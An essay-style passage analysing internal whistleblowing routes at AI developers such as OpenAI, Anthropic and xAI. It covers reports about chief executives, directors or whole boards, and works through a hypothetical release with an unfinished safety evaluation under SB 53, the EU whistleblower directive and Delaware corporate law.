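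Helen Toner, one of the three directors, said in a 2024 podcast interview that two executives had described their experiences with Altman to the board in October 2023 and had provided documents. According to Toner, the executives used the phrase "psychological abuse".

At least one of the disputes between the executives was about safety procedures. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman had told Murati the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need review by a safety board. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

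Sutskever did not send Altman the memo because, he testified, he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also testified that he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. The directors kept their discussions from Altman too. On 17 November, they and Sutskever voted to remove him, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with the board.

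The independent directors formally met the four conditions, since they did not work under Altman and had the legal power to dismiss him. But within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, had threatened to leave unless he returned. He was chief executive again less than a week after his dismissal. A board's power over an executive can therefore be much weaker in practice than under the company's legal documents, particularly when staff don't know why the board is using it.

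OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

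WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. This seems a fair criticism, even if Sutskever was right about the risk of telling Altman early. The directors could have secured the evidence, hired an investigator, put the main allegations to Altman and only then voted. That might have taken a few weeks, and news of it might have leaked. But the directors would have had findings to show the staff, who were given only one sentence about candour.

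Sutskever's vote is another problem, because he wrote the main complaint and then helped to decide on it, partly on the basis of events he knew only through Murati. Without his vote, the three independent directors would have been only half of the six-member board, so his recusal might have prevented the dismissal. Perhaps the dismissal should at least have waited until someone without a stake had checked the memo.

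### OpenAI's current policy

The hotline that the new board added after the review lets staff report Altman without having to know a director. But OpenAI's January 2026 policy has no separate route for reports about executives, and it lists no director among the people staff can report to.

The policy's ordinary steps don't work well for a report about the chief executive. The teams that usually investigate misconduct all ultimately work for the chief executive, so none of them could pass OpenAI's own check for conflicts of interest, and the policy has no provision for that. The board's Audit Committee would be the natural choice, but OpenAI says only that it "may" notify the committee of serious allegations. The investigator is also supposed to agree the outcome with a manager, but a chief executive's only manager is the board.

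AIWI also noticed the missing route and listed it as one of the ways the policy falls short of SB 53. OpenAI ought to have such a route, but AIWI overstates what SB 53 requires. The law's only provision for reports about senior leaders is the exception to quarterly sharing, so a developer can comply without a separate escalation process for them.

### Anthropic's alternative recipients

Anthropic has had an alternative recipient for longer, though not one suited to reports about its chief executive. In an online discussion in 2024, an employee said that reports of breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy went by default to Sam McCandlish, then the Responsible Scaling Officer. People who did not trust McCandlish with a report could escalate it to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the company's president, was responsible for it.

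Commenters asked who would hear a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is Daniela Amodei's brother. One wanted the option of reporting to a director other than the two siblings. The employee thought reporting Dario to Daniela would be fine, but could see why someone might find it uncomfortable. The employee would have emailed another director in that situation, and offered to suggest making this an official option.

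The president was a reasonable choice for reports about the officer. By late 2025 McCandlish, who had since become chief architect, reported directly to her, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). If he already reported to her in 2024, she could overrule him. For a report about the chief executive, she meets at most the first of the four conditions. A president normally works under the chief executive and can't overrule him, and as his sister, she would also fail the test that Anthropic sets for its outside reviewers.

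The reporting policy that Anthropic published in December 2025 still sent reports about the officer to the president, as AIWI noted. Anthropic published a revised version in March 2026 that expanded the reporting channels and let staff choose among senior leaders. In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises that the choice will include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member.

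This is better for reports about the officer, because employees no longer have to trust one person and a director may hear of the case from the start. But an executive who is independent of the officer still works for the chief executive, and Anthropic makes no similar promise about reports on the chief executive's conduct.

Anthropic could also keep its promise of a board member by naming the president again, because both Amodeis are directors. Promising "an independent director" and extending the promise to reports about the chief executive would fix both problems. The Standard reports that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director. He would be an obvious choice, as would either member of the board's safety and risk committee.

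The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, cannot remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, according to an Anthropic spokesperson in TheWrap's late 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It has power over executives through the directors it elects. A trustee who received a report about the chief executive could take it to those directors, but an employee could reach them faster by sending it to them directly.

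### Scores for executive channels

In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute scored eight developers on whether they had a separate channel for reports about senior executives or board members, such as a direct line to the audit committee. Google received 10 out of 10, Anthropic 7, and OpenAI and Meta 5 each. xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received 0.

These scores predate both 2026 policies, so they can't show whether Anthropic's revision helped. Each score also covers reports about both executives and directors, though a company could have a good route for the first and none for the second. Anthropic's 7 seems generous for reports about its chief executive, the case that matters most here, because the alternative recipient at the time was his sister.

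### An example: an unfinished evaluation

Suppose that before releasing a new model, a developer must finish testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The release is due on Thursday. On Tuesday, an engineer sees in the logs that only 120 of the 200 test runs have finished. The team leader says the chief executive wants to release the model on Thursday anyway.

The engineer can prove from the logs that the test is unfinished, but has only heard second-hand that the chief executive gave the order. The team leader may have misunderstood, or may be using the chief executive's name to end an argument. The report should present the two claims separately, so that the recipient can stop the release based on the logs without first deciding who was to blame. It should still mention the chief executive, because otherwise neither SB 53's exception nor any special route will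 apply.

**At Anthropic**, the engineer first has to identify the commitment that the release would break. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires a published risk analysis when the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but it does not require a Risk Report for each release. Even if this model meets that condition and the analysis depends on the unfinished test, the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide that 120 runs are enough, because the officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

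The engineer's route then depends on whether the officer approved the release, which the engineer may not know. If the officer did, the report concerns the officer's conduct and at least one director should receive it. If the chief executive went around the officer, the officer has done nothing wrong, and the promise that a director will receive the report does not apply. This more serious accusation therefore has the weaker route, because the only remaining recipients, the officer and other executives, all work for the chief executive.

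The officer might well push for the test in that case, after just losing an argument that the policy was supposed to settle. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An officer who had not agreed would therefore have good grounds to object, but this depends on one employee having the courage to do so.

The directors may hear about the case too late. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly of a report that is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, and to give it quarterly updates on all the others. If substantiating the report takes until the following week, the model will already be public.

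**At OpenAI**, the engineer would probably send the report to Compliance, openly or through the hotline. Knowingly releasing a model in breach of the company's safety framework looks like an intentional violation of an AI safety policy, which OpenAI treats as misconduct. Compliance would then fail the conflict check, as any team would.

The report might be more effective if filed as an AI Safety Concern, because a decision made with 80 test runs missing would probably fail Compliance's check for sufficient information. Compliance could then take the concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to delay a release. Altman left that committee in September 2024, so he would not be judging his own order. But Compliance decides whether to involve the committee, and it could instead take the concern to senior leadership, which includes the chief executive.

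OpenAI's policy also prohibits retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct. An engineer whose job was to approve the release could therefore decline and rely on that protection, though a company policy may do little to protect anyone from the company's own chief executive.

| Possible recipient | Works under the chief executive | Power over the chief executive | How the report would reach them |
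|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | None, beyond refusing to approve | By default |
| Anthropic: another executive | Yes | None | If the engineer chooses them |
| Anthropic: a director | Not if independent | Yes, together with other directors | Promised only if the report concerns the officer |
| OpenAI: Compliance | Yes | None | By default |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | No | Can delay the release | If Compliance escalates |

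Either company could make the dispute much easier to settle by deciding in advance how a chief executive may override a safety requirement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards specify who can authorise an override, and that whoever authorises one be identified and record the reasons before the release. A compliance officer could then check on Tuesday afternoon whether a signed override existed. If it didn't, the officer could say that the release can't go ahead yet without accusing the chief executive of anything.

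Sharma also suggests that the chief financial officer model the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The engineer's remaining 80 test runs might take four days. Directors who already knew the cost of a 90-day delay could agree to a four-day delay without a long debate.

Without a rule like this, the engineer may want to email an independent director. That is probably the fastest way to reach someone with power over the chief executive, but SB 53 does not clearly protect it. The law covers reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee", and a court might find that the board has such authority but a single director does not. The law clearly protects a report to California's Attorney General if the engineer is a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the release is unlawful or seriously dangerous. With two days left, the engineer could sensibly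 write to both the director and the Attorney General.

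## Reports about board members or the whole board

An engineer who emails an independent director about the chief executive relies on the board to be impartial. That is harder for the board when the report is about directors. Who can judge such a report impartially depends on whether it accuses one director, a chief executive who also sits on the board, or the whole board.

### One accused director

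Suppose an outside director, whose own company is waiting for the new model, phones the head of the evaluation team and presses for a Thursday release with only 120 of the 200 test runs finished. This director is not employed by the developer and cannot dismiss anyone in Compliance. The other directors can take the report, exclude the accused director from their discussions, and decide what to do about the release.

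The report might still reach the accused director by the normal route. If Compliance sends serious cases to the audit committee and the accused director chairs it, Compliance needs another director to report to. A company can fix this easily by naming two directors in its policy and letting the person making the report choose between them. A small committee may also need a substitute member. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, so if a report were about one, the other would have to handle it alone.

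A board has less power over a director than over an employee. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, normally only the people who elect a director can remove that director. The other directors can take away committee seats or ask for a resignation, but to do more they may need to persuade somebody outside the board.

### A chief executive on the board

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each sit on the board that supervises them. A chief executive who is also a director can abstain from voting on a report about their own conduct, but abstaining doesn't prevent them from reading the report.

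A director of a Delaware company can normally see whatever the board sees, including advice from its lawyers. Courts have accepted exceptions when the board openly set up a special committee, or when the director already knew that they and the board were opponents. If three independent directors quietly ask the board's usual lawyers about the unfinished tests, a chief executive who sits on the board may later be entitled to read the answer. The board can avoid this by openly setting up a special committee with its own lawyers.

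If the board openly sets up a committee to investigate a report, the chief executive will know that an investigation is coming. The directors should therefore have someone copy the test logs and messages before the board votes. It would be better still to have a standing committee of independent directors that can open a case and hire lawyers without a new vote.

### How a special committee works

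A special committee is a group of directors the board appoints to deal with one matter. The board's resolution names the members and states which records they can demand, whom they can interview, and whether they can decide the matter or only make recommendations. The accused directors should abstain from voting on it. In the example, the committee would need explicit authority to postpone the release, because a recommendation that arrived on Friday would be useless.

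The committee should choose its own lawyers, at the company's expense. The resolution can also require the company to pay their bills without management's approval, so that a chief financial officer can't limit the investigation by withholding payment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already guarantees this funding for a listed company's audit committee.

People often dispute the independence of such committees because the accused directors' fellow board members, who are sometimes also their friends, appoint the members. In 2003, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a committee at the software company Oracle that was investigating alleged insider trading by four directors. Its two members were Stanford professors who had joined the board after the alleged trades and wrote a report of more than 1,000 pages. But one of the accused directors also taught at Stanford, and others had donated to the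 university or considered donating. The judge did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith, but ruled that they had failed to prove their independence.

That ruling put the burden of proof on the committee because it was asking the court to end a shareholders' lawsuit. An employee who distrusts a committee has no similar right to make it prove anything. Since 2025, Delaware law has also made some challenges harder by presuming that a listed company's directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules.

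OpenAI used a special committee for its review of Altman's dismissal. Its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had taken no part in the dismissal but had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. They may have been fair, but an employee with a complaint about Altman could reasonably have wanted a reviewer whose seat did not come from that deal.

### When the whole board approved the conduct

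Suppose the chief executive told every director on Tuesday that 80 test runs were missing, and they voted unanimously to release the model anyway. Any director who judged the engineer's report would be judging their own vote. The quarterly sharing under SB 53 would not help, because it leaves out accused directors, and here all of them would be accused. If one director had dissented or missed the meeting, that director would be better placed to judge the report, but could not set up a committee without the others' support.

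A report that the board approved an unsafe release is not always a report against the board, because the directors may have acted on false information. If the chief executive told them that the tests were finished when they were not, the engineer's report gives them a good reason to reverse their decision, and they are probably the best people to receive it. The engineer may not know what the directors were told.

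If the directors did know, the board can appoint new directors who took no part in the decision and make them the special committee. This takes weeks or months, and the people under investigation usually help choose the new directors. Alternatively, the report can go to a body above the board. At most companies that body is the shareholders, who can replace directors but are too numerous to receive a confidential report. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a smaller body that could receive one.

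### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors has five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In a later announcement about former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Anthropic said that trustees own no equity in the company, do not share in its profits, and are paid only for their time and service.

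The trustees therefore have no financial stake in the company, unlike nearly everyone else who might judge a report about Anthropic's board. They also don't work for the chief executive, and the board does not elect them.

But the Trust is not one of the recipients for reports that Anthropic promises employees in its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee could still write to a trustee, but SB 53 might not protect them from retaliation, because a trustee does not clearly fit the law's list of recipients.

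The Trust's powers are also poorly suited to an urgent report. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports from the 2026 prospectus that the Trust can remove the directors it elects but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. None of the powers described there would let it postpone a release. Replacing the directors who approved the unfinished tests would be severe and would come too late to stop the release on Thursday.

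The trustees have a milder conflict of interest. They chose most of the directors, so a finding that the board was reckless would reflect badly on their choices. They also consult the company when they select new trustees.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may be weaker than it looks. Before the company filed to go public, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The filing answered part of this. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can still overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. Needing the employees' votes is a meaningful obstacle, since employees might well refuse to side with the founders in a dispute over a suppressed safety report.

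Anthropic could make the Trust a useful recipient of reports about directors without giving it power over daily business. The Trust would need a confidential address for these reports, its own lawyer, a right to see company records, and a promise in the reporting policy that employees can report to it without retaliation. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports could examine test logs on the Trust's behalf. The Trust also has a way to speak publicly, because Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the Trust.

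### What the founders' vote means for Anthropic's directors

Through a company, Founder LLC, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four founders control that vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

Suppose a director in one of these seats upholds a report against Dario Amodei. Amodei and his sister Daniela have two of the seven votes, and would need two more to deny that director another term. The other five founders all work at the company Amodei runs. They could outvote the siblings and keep the director, but the director cannot count on it. Stock exchange independence rules mainly cover employment, payments and family ties, so the director can still qualify as independent.

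A special committee investigating a founder should consist of directors elected by the Trust, because they do not depend on the founders for their seats. The committee should not report through the chair of the board, Daniela Amodei.

She and the other founders also have a large financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts her holding after the offering at about 238 million shares, including options and her husband's stock awards. At the offering price of $83, that is worth nearly $20 billion, so a 1% fall in the share price after a delayed launch would reduce its value by almost $200 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which makes the personal loss much smaller but doesn't remove it.

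The outside directors' stakes are harder to assess. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, had 9,410 shares before the offering, worth about $780,000 at the offering price, which is unlikely to influence a billionaire. But a charitable fund he established expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million in additional shares. Chris Liddell, who sits on the safety and risk committee, proposed to buy $3 million in shares. Purchases like these would not make either director unfit to judge a report, but a special committee should disclose them to the person who made the report.

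The founders' power will end once most of them have left and their special share is gone. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to Reuters. Longer terms would make it harder to punish a director for an unwelcome finding, but also to remove one who had approved something reckless.

### OpenAI's committees and foundation

OpenAI also has a body above the company's board. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, the business that develops and sells the models. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them. Formally, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's Trust because its power covers the whole board instead of a majority.

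When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Group, including Altman, also sat on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the Group's board. If the Group's board had knowingly approved the release with 80 test runs missing, a report to the Foundation's board would have gone to the same people and Kolter.

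Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Its other members at the time, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, also sat on the Group's board. If a report concerned a decision by that board, Kolter would have been the only committee member who had not voted on it. If the committee itself had reviewed the tests and let the release go ahead, he too would have been judging his own work.

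The Audit Committee is an even less certain choice because OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy doesn't name the committee's members, so an employee can't tell from the policy whether an accused director is one of them. The policy also provides no separate route for a report about a director or the whole board. It permits employees to go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first and names the California Attorney General's hotline as one option.

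OpenAI could reduce the overlap by appointing several Foundation directors who have no seat on the Group's board and putting them in charge of reports about that board. They would need their own lawyers and a budget that the Group could not cut. This would also help with reports about Altman, as long as he had no say in choosing these directors.

### xAI and the controlling owner

SpaceX, the rocket company led by chief executive Elon Musk, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, whereas Anthropic's structure spreads it among seven founders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

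If an xAI engineer reports a junior executive, Musk, as controlling owner, may be an excellent recipient, because he has strong reasons to protect the company and nobody can overrule him. But if the engineer reports that Musk himself ordered the release, a special committee reviewing the report would consist of directors he can replace. The committee might still persuade him to wait four days for the tests, but it would be advising him more than judging him.

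The problem can arise even when an owner has far less than half the votes. Although Elon Musk owned only about 22% of Tesla, a Delaware judge found in 2024 that directors who negotiated his pay were not independent of him, partly because of personal and financial ties. The judge cancelled the pay package, but the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy.

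| Developer | One outside director accused | Chief executive accused | Whole board knowingly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The other directors | Independent directors elected by the Trust | The Trust, if Anthropic let it receive reports |
| OpenAI | The other directors | Independent directors with their own lawyers | Foundation directors with no seat at the Group, if they took no part |
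| xAI | The other directors, unless Musk was involved | Nobody, if Musk is the accused | Nobody |

### Why some reports need an outside recipient

People who took part in a decision should not judge a complaint about it, and neither should people who depend on them. If the whole board knowingly made the decision, the report has no impartial recipient inside the company, because all the directors took part and all the employees depend on them. A law firm that the board hires also depends on the board.

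This argument might not apply to a body like Anthropic's Trust, because the trustees neither vote on releases nor depend on the directors. But their independence only helps if employees can report to the Trust and it has the means to investigate. Until then, an Anthropic employee with a report about the whole board is in much the same position as one at OpenAI.

According to recital 62 of the European Union directive, authorities are better placed to act when the "ultimate responsibility holder" is involved. Article 10, which is binding, lets workers report to an authority either directly or after trying the internal channel. An engineer in Munich who goes directly needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it, but doesn't have to prove that the board is biased.

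National authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. An authority without power over the matter must pass the report to one that has it. If the authorities take no appropriate action in time, the directive also protects an engineer who then goes public. If the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, the engineer can go public immediately and still be protected.

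### California's Attorney General

A covered employee in California can report to the state's Attorney General without first using the company's channel. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline also takes reports that a company has violated its fiduciary responsibilities, and these could include complaints about directors. The office can investigate a report or refer it to another agency.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include making false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework. If a developer committed in its framework to 200 test runs before release, releasing the model after 120 could be a violation.

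The $1 million fine is small for Anthropic, which takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes, based on the third-quarter figure that thezvi reports. SB 53 also does not let the Attorney General order a company to postpone a release, although the office could ask a court for an injunction under other state laws. The directors might worry more about a lawsuit that exposed their decision than about the fine.

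State attorneys general also have a role at OpenAI because they supervise charities, which have no shareholders to hold their directors to account. Before its restructuring, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about safety and the Foundation's control. If the Foundation's directors ignored these commitments, either office would be a suitable recipient for a report, and neither depends on the board.

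### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers over a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can use these powers regardless of who in the company made the decision. Someone who reports through the office's whistleblower tool can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the staff.

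The directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities. That helps the engineer in Munich but may not help one in San Francisco, because SB 53's list of protected recipients includes no foreign regulator. A covered employee in California would be safer reporting to the Attorney General, and could mention in the report that the model is also sold in Europe.

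### Objections to going outside

A common objection is that authorities have too few people who understand advanced models. This is a problem for the Attorney General's office, which is staffed mostly by lawyers and has many other industries to watch. It matters less when the report rests on a simple fact, since a lawyer can count 120 completed runs and ask the developer why it stopped there. But the office would have to hire an expert to help settle a dispute about whether all 200 questions were too easy. The AI Office has technical staff and can draw on a scientific panel of independent experts, though they too would know less about an unreleased model than its developers do.

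Companies also worry, with some reason, that a report could reveal trade secrets such as unreleased test results or instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. The law offers considerable protection. The European directive prohibits authorities from using or disclosing trade secrets beyond what proper follow-up requires. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. A 2016 US federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. These laws don't prevent theft from the authority's own computers, so the engineer should describe dangerous material in general terms and let investigators ask for what they need.

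Reports about conduct that breaks no law are the most difficult. Suppose the company finished all 200 tests and published the results accurately, and the directors decided that a 2% chance of a serious attack was acceptable. The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules it covers, so it might include a provider that assessed a systemic risk only as a formality and then ignored the result. In California, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General even if nobody has violated SB 53.

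But the Attorney General may have no violation to take to court, and could do little more than ask questions or alert another agency. Anthropic's trustees or independent Foundation directors at OpenAI could judge whether the reported risk was acceptable even if it was legal, which a prosecutor cannot do. The engineer would have reason to tell them as well as the Attorney General, if either company provided a safe way to reach them.
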